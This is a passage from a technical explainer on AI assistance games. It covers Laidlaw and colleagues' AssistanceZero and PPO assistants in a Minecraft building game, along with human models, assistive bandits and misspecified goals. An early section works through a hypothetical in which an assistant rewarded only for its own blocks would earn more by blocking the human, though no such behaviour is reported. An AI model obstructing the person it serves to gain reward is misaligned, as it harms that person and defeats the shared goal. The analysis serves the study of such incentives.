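To reduce the noise, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for blocks that it placed or broke itself. Without this change, PPO assistants either moved around and did nothing or kept placing and breaking the same block. But with it, the two players no longer share a reward, so PPO is no longer solving the assistance game. They warn that the change could be dangerous, because an assistant might earn more reward by stopping the human from working.

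For example, suppose a house needs four more blocks and each player can lay one per step. If they work together, they finish in two steps, and with the discount factor of 0.95 their shared reward is $2 + 2 \times 0.95 = 3.9$. The assistant's own two blocks account for half of this, or 1.95. If it instead blocks the human's way and lays all four blocks itself, the total is

$$1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + 0.95^3 \approx 3.71.$$

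Under the shared reward, cooperating earns 3.9 and getting in the way earns 3.71. If only the assistant's own blocks count, getting in the way still earns 3.71, but cooperating earns only 1.95. Laidlaw and colleagues don't report that any of their assistants got in the way.

Another fix was a *block-placing loss*, an extra training signal that applies when the assistant places a block in a cell that the blueprint fills. It pushes the network towards the correct block type for that cell, even if the assistant chose the wrong one. The researchers say that without it, placing the wrong material in the right cell would earn 0. (By the definition of edit distance it should earn −1, because someone now has to break the block before placing the right one.) The loss uses the blueprint, which is available to the training program but not to the assistant. Its weight falls to zero over the first two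 million steps, after which the assistant learns from reward alone.

The two repairs worked only together. In a larger set of experiments, a PPO assistant without memory built 7.2% of the house with both repairs, 0.3% with the block-placing loss and the original shared reward, and 0.0% with the own-blocks reward alone. The table above gives 3.5% for what appears to be that last set-up. Either results vary a lot between training runs or one of the figures is wrong, so the small differences between the PPO rows are weak evidence.

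The researchers also trained the network to predict the blueprint directly, using a separate output and a *goal-prediction loss*. When they added this to the best PPO set-up, the assistant's share fell from 7.2% to 2.8%, even though the loss provides a training signal about the hidden goal at every step, whether or not the assistant places a block. Of the 21 variants in the larger set, only these two had an assistant that built more than 1% of the house. In the worst variant, which had the goal-prediction loss but lacked PPO's usual bonus for trying varied actions, the assistant's share was −14.4%, meaning that it undid more correct work than it contributed. The pair completed only 62.4% of the house, less than the human model managed alone.

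PPO still struggled when it was rewarded only for the assistant's own blocks, which removes the noise from the human's blocks, so that noise can't be the whole problem. PPO trained for less time than AssistanceZero, with 300 rounds of data collection against 500 of the same size, but more rounds would probably do little for an assistant that has stopped placing blocks. The goal-prediction loss can improve the network's prediction of the blueprint, but PPO never uses that prediction to calculate the reward for placing a block, so it still has to learn which actions are worth taking through noisy trial and error.

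## AssistanceZero: predicting rewards and human actions, then searching

Unlike PPO, AssistanceZero uses its prediction of the blueprint to calculate which blocks are worth placing. One neural network predicts the blueprint and the human's next action, and a search uses both predictions to compare the assistant's options.

### What AlphaZero has and an assistant lacks

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). AlphaZero's network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's final result. Before every move in training, the program runs 800 simulations. Each follows a promising line of play to a position the search hasn't yet examined, and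 the network estimates the result from there. The program then picks a move, favouring the moves it explored most. Later it trains the network to match the search's move probabilities and the actual result of the game. As the network improves, the search improves too, which provides better training targets for the network.

All this depends on knowing the rules, which Silver and colleagues built into AlphaZero. The program can therefore compute the position after any simulated move and score a finished game. It can also use its own network to choose moves for both sides, because the players see the same board and want opposite results.

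An assistant in the building game can also compute the next grid from both players' actions. But it can't determine what the human will do or whether a given block is right, because both depend on the hidden blueprint. It therefore can't choose the human's moves the way AlphaZero chooses an opponent's. It can't use the fixed human model to predict them either, because that model needs the blueprint as an input.

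*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that also learns the rules of the game. MuZero's learned model allows only one outcome for each action, but a human might respond to the same block in many ways. AssistanceZero keeps the known rules of the building game and learns only the two things they leave out, the rewards and the human's actions.

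### Four outputs from one network

The network's input describes each cell of the grid: the block there now, any player standing there, and which player last changed it. It also includes the time and the players' inventories. Six blocks of layers combine each cell with its neighbours up to two cells away, so information can travel right across the 11-cell grid. Two further layers give the network a memory of earlier steps, kept separately for each cell. The outputs can therefore depend on the whole history $h$ and not only on the present grid. With $\phi$ for the network's weights, they are:

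- the *policy* $\pi^\phi(a^R \mid h)$, a probability for each action the assistant could take;
- the *value* $\hat V^\phi(h)$, an estimate of the discounted reward still to come;
- the *goal prediction* $\hat p^\phi(\theta \mid h)$, which gives a probability for each of the ten block types in each cell of the blueprint;
- the *human action prediction* $\hat p^\phi(a^H \mid h)$, a probability for each action the human could take next.

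AlphaZero has the policy and the value. The other two outputs are Laidlaw and colleagues' addition.

### Training the four outputs

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss with five terms. For one step $t$ of play, it is

$$\begin{aligned} &\lambda_{\text{policy}}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_t^{\text{MCTS}} \,\|\, \pi^\phi(\cdot \mid h_t)\big) + \lambda_{\text{value}} \big(\hat V^\phi(h_t) - G_t\big)^2 - \lambda_{\text{reward}} \log \hat p^\phi(\theta \mid h_t) \\ &\quad + \lambda_{\text{prev-rew}}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\hat p^\phi(\theta \mid h_t) \,\|\, \hat p_t(\theta)\big) - \lambda_{\text{action}} \log \hat p^\phi(a_t^H \mid h_t). \end{aligned}$$

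$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. $\pi_t^{\text{MCTS}}$ is the set of action probabilities that the search produced, $G_t$ is the discounted reward the players went on to earn, and $\hat p_t(\theta)$ is the network's goal prediction at the time of play. Each $\lambda$ is a weight:

| Term | What it pulls the network towards | Weight |
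|---|---|---|
| Policy | the search's action probabilities | 1 |
| Value | the reward that followed | 0.01 |
| Goal | the true blueprint | 3 |
| Goal penalty | the network's own earlier goal prediction | rises from 0 to 30 |
| Human action | what the human model did | 1 |

The goal and human action terms train the network by ordinary supervised learning. The training program has the blueprint and records every action, so it can provide the correct labels after each step. In PPO, the reward gave information about a cell only when one of the players changed it, but the goal term covers all 1,100 cells at every step.

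These two terms also train the network to predict probabilities that match the true frequencies. Suppose that across many similar histories, a certain cell of the blueprint holds planks 70% of the time and air the rest. Predicting 0.7 for planks gives an average loss of 0.61, using natural logarithms. Predicting 0.95 gives 0.93, because the loss is large in the 30% of cases where the cell holds air. The loss is lowest when the prediction equals the true frequency, which is also the probability Bayes' rule would give. The network thus learns an approximate belief without applying Bayes' rule or listing any goals. Its prior comes from the training houses, and it learns how to interpret human actions from the human model, so it will misinterpret the actions of people who build differently.

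The value term still has a noisy target because it learns from the same kind of rewards that caused major problems for PPO. The policy learns from the search instead of from these rewards.

The goal penalty addresses overfitting caused by long games. The training program plays 256 games in parallel and pauses them every 64 steps to update the network. A full game of 1,500 steps lasts for about 23 rounds of updates, so the same few hundred blueprints keep coming up as the right answers. The program also reuses each recorded step about four times on average. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the goal prediction overfitted to the most recent houses. The network could do well by memorizing the current blueprints, which doesn't help with a new house.

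The penalty limits how far a prediction can move from what it was before the network trained on that stretch of play. For example, if the network originally gave planks a probability of 0.70 in a cell where the blueprint does hold planks, the goal term alone would push the prediction towards 1. With the penalty, and the final weights of 3 and 30, the two terms balance at about 0.73. No single house can move the prediction far, but the network can still learn gradually because each new round of play supplies fresh predictions to compare with.

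### From probabilities to rewards

In an invented example, the goal prediction gives an empty cell at the top of a wall a 0.7 chance of planks and a 0.3 chance of air. Placing planks there earns +1 if the blueprint has planks and −1 if it has air, so the expected reward is $0.7 - 0.3 = +0.4$. Doing nothing earns 0, so the assistant places the block.

The human then breaks another planks block further along the same row. That suggests the whole row is too high, and the prediction for the assistant's cell changes to 0.1 planks and 0.9 air. Breaking the block now earns +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, or +0.8 on average, so the assistant breaks it. Laidlaw and colleagues' video of the walls that were one block too tall shows this kind of behaviour with a real player.

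If $p$ is the probability that the blueprint has a certain block type in a cell, placing that type in the empty cell has an expected immediate reward of $2p - 1$, and breaking a block of that type has an expected immediate reward of $1 - 2p$. Placing a block therefore has a positive expected immediate reward only if $p$ is above 0.5. Suppose a cell has a 0.4 chance of planks, 0.35 of stone and 0.25 of air. The blueprint probably has a block there, but the expected reward is −0.2 for placing planks and −0.3 for placing stone. The assistant does better to work elsewhere until the human shows which material the wall needs.

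The same arithmetic works for a whole house because the edit distance is a sum over cells. Write $r_c(k)$ for the reward in cell $c$ if the blueprint has block type $k$ there, and $\hat p_c(k \mid h)$ for the predicted probability of that type. Then

$$\sum_{\theta \in \Theta} \hat p(\theta \mid h)\, R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) = \sum_{c} \sum_{k} \hat p_c(k \mid h)\, r_c(k).$$

The left-hand side has about $10^{400}$ terms. On the right, only the cells a player has just changed matter, so there are at most two cells with ten block types each. The two sides are equal even if the cells depend on each other, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. For example, if a row of blocks is either all there or all missing, with equal probability, then each block has a 0.5 probability of being there, which is enough to calculate the expected reward for placing any of them.

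This lets AssistanceZero plan without a list of goals. Adding a cell multiplies the number of possible grids by ten but adds only ten numbers to the goal prediction.

### One simulation, step by step

The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. Each node of its tree is a history, and each branch is a pair of actions, one by each player. During training, the assistant runs 100 simulations before every action. A simulation goes like this:

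1. **Select an assistant action.** At history $h$, the search picks the action with the highest
$$Q(h, a^R) + c\, \pi^\phi(a^R \mid h)\, \frac{\sqrt{N(h)}}{1 + N(h, a^R)}.$$
$Q$ is the action's average value so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. $N(h, a^R)$ counts how often the search has tried the action at $h$, $N(h)$ is the total for all actions there, and $c$ is 1. The second part is a bonus for actions that the policy favours but the search has rarely tried. With a policy probability of 0.3 and 16 simulations so far, the bonus is 1.2 for an untried action and 0.3 for one with three tries. Suppose the search picks the planks worth +0.4.

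2. **Sample a human action.** The search draws it from the human action prediction. Say the human lays a stone block in a cell where the goal prediction gave stone a probability of 0.5.

3. **Update the history.** The rules determine the new grid. Adding it and both actions to $h$ gives a longer history $h'$.

4. **Predict the goal again.** The network reads $h'$ and gives new outputs. Since the human has just placed stone in that cell, its probability of stone rises to 0.95.

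5. **Estimate the reward.** The assistant's planks are worth 0.4 and the human's stone is worth $2 \times 0.95 - 1 = 0.9$, which makes 1.3. If the search has visited $h'$ before, it repeats the process from there. Otherwise the simulation stops.

6. **Back up the value.** If the value output at $h'$ is 6, this simulation's estimate for placing the planks is $1.3 + 0.95 \times 6 = 7.0$, with the discount factor of 0.95. If two earlier simulations gave 6.4 and 6.1, the new average is 6.5. A longer simulation would update every action along its path.

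After the last simulation, the assistant chooses an action with probability proportional to its visit count raised to the power 1.5, so an action with 40 visits is eight times as likely to be chosen as one with 10.

The assistant can place a block in thousands of ways but can wait in only one, so Laidlaw and colleagues split the choice of action in step 1. The search first picks a type of action, such as placing, breaking or moving up, and then picks the cell and block type if the action needs them. Even with this split, most of the 100 simulations probably look only a few steps ahead and use the value output to estimate the rest, because a simulation ends whenever the sampled human action is new at that point in the tree.

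Unlike QMDP, which assumes that the goal is about to be revealed, this search accounts for continued uncertainty. In each simulated future, the assistant's belief about the goal depends on what the human has done by then. The value output also reflects this uncertainty because it is trained on games in which the assistant remained uncertain. The search can therefore favour an action because the human's response would be informative.

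### The belief before and after the human's action

In step 5, the search scored the assistant's planks with the belief it held before the human acted, and the human's stone with the belief after. Laidlaw and colleagues write this as

$$\hat R(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_{\theta} R^H(s, a^H; \theta)\, \hat p^\phi(\theta \mid h') + \sum_{\theta} R^R(s, a^R; \theta)\, \hat p^\phi(\theta \mid h),$$

where $R^H$ and $R^R$ are the parts of the reward due to each player's action.

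The human's part needs the later belief because the human can see the blueprint. Before the human acted, stone had a probability of only 0.5 in that cell, which would make the block worth 0. But people who can see the blueprint mostly place blocks where they belong, so the placement is evidence that stone is right. A search that used the earlier belief would treat the human as if they couldn't see the blueprint, and would underestimate both the value of their work and the harm of getting in their way.

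The assistant's own choice contains no such evidence, because the assistant can't see the blueprint. The earlier belief is therefore already correct, and the later one would only add noise. Suppose there are two things the human might do next. With probability 0.6 the human carries on with the wall, which raises the probability of planks in the assistant's cell from 0.7 to 0.9. With probability 0.4 the human starts on the roof, which lowers it to 0.4. Scored with the later belief, the assistant's block is worth +0.8 in the first case and −0.2 in the second. The average is

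$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times (-0.2) = 0.4,$$

exactly what the earlier belief gives every time. But individual simulations would differ from this average by about 0.5. If the search tried the block only four times, its estimate would typically be off by about 0.25, which could easily change the choice between two actions of similar value.

### What separate cells leave out

Because the network predicts each cell separately, a single goal prediction can't represent how the cells depend on each other. Suppose the top row of a wall, ten blocks long, is either complete or absent, with equal probability. The network assigns each block a probability of 0.5. Sampling the ten cells independently from those probabilities would produce one of the two real possibilities only about once in 512 tries, and a row with gaps otherwise. The goal prediction is therefore a poor way to generate complete houses,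 for instance to show the human a sketch and ask whether it is right. A planner like that of Puig and colleagues, which starts from complete sampled goals, couldn't use it directly.

The search can recover much of the missing dependence between cells, because the network's predictions change with the history. If the simulated human lays the first block of the row, the network can use the new history to raise the probabilities for the other nine towards 1. Silver and Veness (2010), in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, prove that a POMDP has the same values as an ordinary MDP whose states are histories. To plan in that MDP, the search needs only the expected reward at each history and the probability of each next observation. With perfect predictions, therefore, predicting each cell separately would lose nothing in the building game.

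The network's predictions aren't perfect, though, and each simulated future isn't based on a single blueprint. The simulated human might lay stone at one step and brick beside it at the next, as if building two different houses. POMCP, the algorithm Silver and Veness introduced, avoids this by sampling one complete hidden state at the start of each simulation and using it throughout. In this game, that would mean sampling a whole house and running the human model on it. But POMCP also updates its belief by keeping only the sampled states whose simulated observations match what really happened. With thousands of possible human actions at each step, few sampled houses would keep matching for long.

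*Learned Belief Search* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) takes an intermediate approach in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards. Like AssistanceZero, the method learns its belief by supervised training, but it predicts each hidden card given the ones before it, so the cards in a sampled hand are consistent with each other. With the standard five cards, it achieved about 90% of the improvement from search with exact beliefs, in less than a quarter of the time. With seven cards, the exact search ran out of memory. Using this method for houses would require predicting up to 576 cells in turn for every sample, while AssistanceZero predicts all its cell probabilities at once.

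Hu and colleagues also found that simulations that ran to the end of the game did slightly worse than those that stopped after 16 steps. They suggest that longer simulations reach situations that were rare in training, where the learned belief is less accurate. Any learned belief may have this weakness. AssistanceZero's short simulations reduce the risk, but an unusual human action can still produce a history unlike any in its training.

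With some goals, even perfect probabilities for each cell would not be enough to choose what to build. Suppose the blueprint has either two planks blocks or two stone blocks, with equal probability, and the players earn 1 only if both blocks are right. Building a matching pair has an expected reward of 0.5, and building one of each has an expected reward of 0. The separate predictions give planks and stone a probability of 0.5 each in both cells, so they don't show that a matching pair is better.

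A different problem arises with the builder in Lazarski and Fisac's game, who doesn't mind where a shape stands or which way it faces. Suppose the builder wants a two-by-two square flat on the ground and has laid one block. Adding a block on any of its four sides would be progress and worth +1. But four different squares contain the first block, and each neighbouring cell belongs to only two of them. If the assistant predicted each cell separately, it would give each neighbouring cell a probability of 0.5 and value a block there at 0. It would treat the builder's indifference as uncertainty and have no reason to help.

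Computer programs are also hard to score piece by piece. A test may pass only if several lines work together, so getting one line right has no fixed reward. An assistant could still learn to predict such goals, but it would have to predict each goal as a whole or find another way to estimate the average reward.

### Results in the building game

Training took 500 rounds. Each round advanced the 256 games by 64 steps, for a total of $500 \times 256 \times 64 = 8{,}192{,}000$ steps, or about 5,500 full-length games. By comparison, AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess. However, AssistanceZero ran 100 simulations for each step, or more than 800 million in total.

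Laidlaw and colleagues gave the assistant the same test as PPO, with the same human model as its partner:

| Assistant | House completed | Human model's placements and removals | Assistant's share of the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best PPO assistant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search in the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

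AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the human model's placements and removals by 21%, from 200 to 158. The human model built about 71% of the house alone but 53% with the assistant, so the pair completed only nine percentage points more. Much of the assistant's work therefore replaced work the human model would otherwise have done. This is still useful, since saving effort is part of the goal, but about a fifth of the house remained unbuilt.

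The test used new houses but the same human model the assistant had trained with, so the result doesn't show how well the assistant would help someone who builds differently.

Laidlaw and colleagues then removed one part of the algorithm at a time. In these tests, the full version built 25.2% of the house rather than 27.0%, with a margin of error of 4.6 points. The wider margins suggest the tests used far fewer games.

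| Version | House completed | Human model's placements and removals | Assistant's share of the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full algorithm | 77.5% | 154 | 25.2% ± 4.6 |
| No memory | 69.0% | 192 | −0.6% ± 5.2 |
| No goal penalty | 76.8% | 167 | 18.1% ± 5.1 |

Without memory, the AssistanceZero assistant was no help, whereas PPO did slightly better without it. The input shows who last changed each cell, but not what was there before or in what order the human worked. If the human was the last to change a cell that is now empty, they could have been digging a hole for the foundation or removing a mistake. AssistanceZero's network learns to interpret such evidence by training on the true blueprint at every step, which may be why it could use memory when PPO couldn't.

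The evidence for the goal penalty is weaker. Removing it lowered performance by seven points, about the same as the combined margin of error for the two results.

Neither test removes the goal prediction, the human action prediction or the search during training. The main evidence for separating prediction from action is therefore the comparison with PPO, which also differs in other ways, including its use of memory and the amount of training. However, PPO did not improve when its network also learned to predict the blueprint, which supports the separation.

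The memory lets AssistanceZero adapt to a new house during a game, while its weights stay fixed. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* describes an open-source Minecraft assistant that has the same basic design but also retrains its network on recordings of its user's games. Gensyn now lists BlockAssist as no longer actively maintained.

### Why the assistant can do without search

Turning off the search in the test made no difference to the result. Without search, the assistant chose each action from its policy output in one pass through the network, as a PPO assistant does. AssistanceZero's advantage over PPO must therefore come from training, in which the policy learned to imitate the search, rather than from extra computation during play.

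Similarly, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero, once trained, still played Atari games well when it chose moves from its policy alone. They took this to mean that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search. Running more simulations during search improved play only slightly in Atari, but much more in Go.

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues tested MuZero's uses of search separately on eight tasks. They set the score of an untrained policy at 0% and that of the full program at 100%. A version that looked only one step ahead when training its policy, and never used search to choose its actions, had a median score of 46.7%. Using a deeper search only to give the policy better targets raised the median to 68.5%. Using the deeper search only to choose actions during training, so that the network learned from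 better games, gave a median of 66.7%. They conclude that planning is most useful during learning.

AssistanceZero fits this pattern, but search may be able to add more than its test showed. Laidlaw and colleagues used 100 simulations per action in training but 20 in the test, because a GeForce 1080 Ti graphics card could run only about 20 in real time. With thousands of possible actions, 20 simulations may be too few to improve on a policy that has already learned from longer searches.

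Turning search off in this way is convenient for users, and the instructions for the game's code, *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, recommend it on computers without a graphics card. It also changes how the assistant chooses its actions. With search, the assistant calculates the expected reward of its options from an explicit prediction of the blueprint. Without search, it still makes that prediction but doesn't use it to choose an action, so a person who inspected the prediction couldn't be sure that it explained what the assistant did next.

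## Where the model of the human comes from

AssistanceZero trained for more than eight million steps with a human model as its partner, and no person took part in any of them.

The model of the human serves as the assistant's training partner, so it determines which situations the assistant practises. If the simulated builder never lays a crooked wall, the assistant gets no practice at helping someone who does. The model also determines how the assistant interprets each action. If the simulated builder breaks blocks only to correct mistakes, the assistant will treat every broken block as a correction, even if a real player broke it by accident.

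### Eight simulated builders

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two were trained to maximise reward by building a known house alone, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. The PPO model is roughly Boltzmann-rational.

Three other models use *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network to reproduce recorded human actions. The recordings cover 18 episodes by five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. The person built alone in half of the episodes and was helped in the other half by an experienced player who did not see the blueprint. One clone learned from the solo episodes, one from the assisted episodes and one from all 18. The last three models are versions of *piKL*, which adds a search to each clone.

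The researchers used *cross entropy* to measure how well a model predicts people's actions. It is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the action the person took, so lower scores are better. A score of 1.89 means the model typically gave the person's action a probability of $e^{-1.89}$, or about 15%. They scored the clones and piKL on recordings left out of training, and also measured how much of a house each model completed alone.

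| Human model | Cross entropy, person alone | Cross entropy, person with helper | Built in 5 min | Built in 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Clone, solo episodes | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 58% |
| Clone, assisted episodes | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 71% |
| Clone, all episodes | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL, solo episodes | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 82% |
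| piKL, assisted episodes | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 92% |
| piKL, all episodes | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward-maximising models build far too fast and predict people very badly. A model that gave all 20,000 or so actions the same probability would score about 9.9, so the PPO model predicts worse than a uniform guess. Cross entropy heavily penalises confident mistakes. When a person takes an action to which the model gave a one-in-a-million probability, it adds 13.8 to the sum. People can lay the blocks of a wall in many orders, and they also wander about and hesitate. A model that has learned one efficient order gives almost no probability to the other orders, or to wandering and hesitating.

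Eighteen episodes is very little data, so the researchers randomly swapped the block types during training, which let a recording of a stone wall also serve as an example of a plank wall. Without this, the best clone's score, where lower is better, rose from 1.89 to 2.41. Removing the clone's memory of earlier steps raised the score to 2.13, which is evidence against the simplification that a person's action depends only on the present state and the goal. With memory, a single model can also adjust to a player's skill after seeing how they start.

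The best clone predicts each action well but completes only 71% of a house in 20 minutes, while people complete 95%. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to *compounding errors*. If a clone has a 1% chance at each step of doing something no person would do, such as leaving a stray block in a doorway, the chance of at least one slip over 100 steps is 63%. After a slip, the grid looks unlike anything in the recordings, so the next prediction is less reliable and another slip becomes more likely. Cross entropy doesn't measure this effect, because it is calculated only on situations that people created.

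### Combining imitation with search

piKL corrects the clone's drift by looking for actions that earn reward. It uses the same selection rule as AssistanceZero's search, in which each action's score is its average value plus a bonus proportional to $c\,\pi(a)$. Here $\pi$ is the clone's policy. Since the human model can see the blueprint, the search knows the rewards and doesn't have to predict them.

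The constant $c$ sets the balance between reward and imitation. After many simulations, the actions that the search keeps trying all have about the same score, $m$. Setting the score of an action equal to $m$ and solving for its share of the $N$ simulations gives approximately

$$\frac{N(a)}{N} \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{N}} \cdot \frac{\pi(a)}{m - Q(a)}.$$

The larger the constant $c$, the closer piKL stays to the clone. Suppose the clone assigns 80% probability to an idle step, worth 0, and 20% to laying a useful block, worth 1. After 100 simulations, about 92% of visits go to the useful block with $c = 1$, 45% with $c = 10$, 27% with $c = 30$ and 24% with $c = 50$.

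Laidlaw and colleagues measured the same trade-off in the building game:

| $c$ | Cross entropy, person alone | Built in 5 min | Built in 10 min | Built in 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.28 | 60% | 82% | 92% |
| 30 | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| 50 | 1.91 | 36% | 65% | 88% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The researchers chose 30, so piKL's humanlike pace partly results from tuning. A search never tries thousands of the possible actions. Those actions would have a probability of zero, and a single one of them in the recordings would make the cross entropy infinite. The researchers therefore used an approximation that gives every action a nonzero probability, both to score piKL and to train assistants with it.

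piKL plans as though the other player will do nothing, so its search never chooses a block in order to inform the helper. Any teaching in its behaviour has to come from the recordings, and an assistant that trains with it learns a mostly literal reading of people's actions. This may explain why search costs more accuracy in company. It raises the best clone's cross entropy by 0.09 when the person is alone and by 0.21 when they have a helper.

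Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an AssistanceZero assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all of them, for 100 episodes per pair. Most assistants reduced the simulated builder's work without leaving more of the house unfinished. Those trained with piKL did best overall, and those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst. The clone from all 18 episodes had the lowest cross entropy, so the best predictor was not the best training partner. Similarly, Milli and Dragan's pragmatic robot used a more accurate model of people's moves but did not guess their goals any better.

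The test somewhat favours assistants trained with recorded behaviour, because six of the eight test partners came from the same 18 episodes. It also doesn't show which human model produces the best assistant for real people. That would require people to play with several of these assistants, but the researchers chose only one for their later study, the one trained with the piKL model from all episodes.

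### People who are still learning what they want

The player in Minecraft can see the blueprint, but someone arranging a desk may be trying out positions to find one they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this case with four slot machines, each of which pays out with its own unknown probability. In each of 50 rounds, the person names a machine, and the robot plays that machine or another. The person sees the payout, but the robot sees only which machines the person names.

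Chan and colleagues simulated five kinds of learner and trained a robot for each. They also trained a robot on the usual assumption that the person already knows the best machine and sometimes names another by mistake. The table gives the change in total payout compared with no help:

| How the person chooses | Robot with the right model | Robot that assumes the person knows |
|---|---|---|
| Best machine so far, with occasional random tries | +2.13 | −3.95 |
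| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each machine as often as it is likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Machines that might be better than they look, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| A nearly optimal learning strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A robot that ignored the person's learning was worse than no help in four of the five cases. A robot with the right model of the person also did slight harm to the nearly optimal learner, who had little to gain from an imperfectly trained robot. The error started when the robot inferred the payouts from the person's choices. For three of the learners, a robot that assumed the person already knew the payouts estimated them less accurately after watching five choices than before watching any.

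Such errors can reinforce themselves. Suppose one machine is known to pay half the time, and another pays 80% of the time but didn't pay the one time the person tried it. If the person always picks the machine with the best results so far, they will name the first one every round. A robot that always plays the machine the person has named most often treats this as a settled preference, and neither of them will ever try the second machine again. A robot that allowed for the person still learning would play the second machine a few more times and watch whether the person's choice changed.

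A person who learns well alone isn't necessarily easy to help. Someone who stays with a machine after a win and switches after a loss does poorly alone, but the robot can infer from each choice whether the last round paid. When the robot had the right model of this person, the two together came within about 3.5 payouts of always playing the best machine, compared with 3.2 for the best unaided learner. The robot trained for the first learner in the table also helped the next three, so some wrong models do much less damage than others. But all of these learners were simulated, and no one has shown that real people follow any of the five strategies.

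### When the true goal isn't on the list

Bayes' rule divides all of an assistant's belief among the goals the assistant considers, even if none of them is right. Suppose the assistant considers only a hut and a hall, which it thinks are equally likely, but the builder is making a tower. The builder's next move has a 2% probability if the goal is a hall and 0.2% if it is a hut. The move is unlikely under both goals, but the assistant's belief in the hall still rises from 50% to 91%.

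*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm carrying a cup past someone, who pushes the arm away because it is too close to their body. The robot can represent goals about the cup's height above the table but not about its distance from people. The push also lowers the arm a little, so the robot concludes that the person wants the cup nearer the table.

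Their remedy is to ask whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change that the robot noticed. Let $u_H$ be the actual push, and $u^*$ the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The estimate of the person's apparent rationality is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\big(\|u_H\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\big)},$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push. In a made-up two-dimensional case, someone pushes with a force of 1 downwards and 3 sideways. A straight push of 1 downwards would have lowered the arm just as far, so $\hat\beta = 2/(2 \times 9) \approx 0.11$. With a sideways force of only 0.3, it would be about 11. The robot converts $\hat\beta$ into a probability that the push concerned something it knows about, and learns less from the push when that probability is low.

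Bobu and colleagues recorded 12 people pushing a robot arm to correct its distance from the table, its distance from their body, or the angle of the cup. They then computed what the robot would have inferred if it had known about only some of these features. The estimated rationality was significantly higher when the robot knew about the feature the person was correcting ($p = 0.0017$). Pushes meant to correct an unknown feature still noticeably changed the known ones, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things people did not intend to teach it. In a further study, where people corrected a robot as it learned, the method reduced this unintended learning.

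*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) generalizes this with a joint belief over the goal and $\beta$. In the tower example, suppose the helper initially gives a 50% chance to $\beta = 0$, under which each of ten possible moves has a probability of 10%. After the builder's odd move, the chance that $\beta = 0$ rises to 90%, and the belief in the hall reaches only 54%. The move is mostly evidence that the helper's model doesn't fit the builder, which is a good reason to wait or ask.

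The method works less well as the set of goals grows, because a rich enough set will contain some goal that fits almost any single action. Bobu and colleagues say that the robot then needs much more input before it can tell that no single goal explains all of it. AssistanceZero is an extreme case because its goal prediction can represent any structure that fits in the grid, but it learned which structures are likely from a collection of houses. If a player built a boat, the assistant would have no separate measure of confidence to help it detect that what it learned from houses doesn't apply.

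### When people reject good suggestions

An assistant that only gives advice still needs a model of the human, because it has to interpret rejections. Someone planning a day trip might turn down a museum because they dislike museums, or because they won't consider anything far from their chosen route. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) describes an assistant that keeps a joint belief over the person's goal and biases. It can then choose advice that distinguishes between the two explanations, such as a museum close to the route.

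They tested the assistant on simulated people choosing among 100 sights, about half of whom refused to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. After 11 interactions, it did significantly better than versions that assumed everyone or no one had this bias. In a second task, simulated managers decided how much of three products to make, and some consistently expected too much or too little demand. The managers earned 123.7 on average without help and 185.5 with advice. A program that was given the true reward and made every decision itself earned 187.6.

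These results are close to a best case, since the simulated people behaved exactly as the assistant's model allowed. De Peuter and Kaski point out that their tests don't cover errors in that model, and cite earlier work showing that it isn't always possible to distinguish what someone wants from their biases by observing only their behaviour.

People may also reject a good suggestion because it takes too much work to check. A programmer might accept a small patch but turn down a better rewrite of the whole file. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model the probability of acceptance as

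$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-\kappa\,[\Delta V - \rho\, d^2]\big)}.$$

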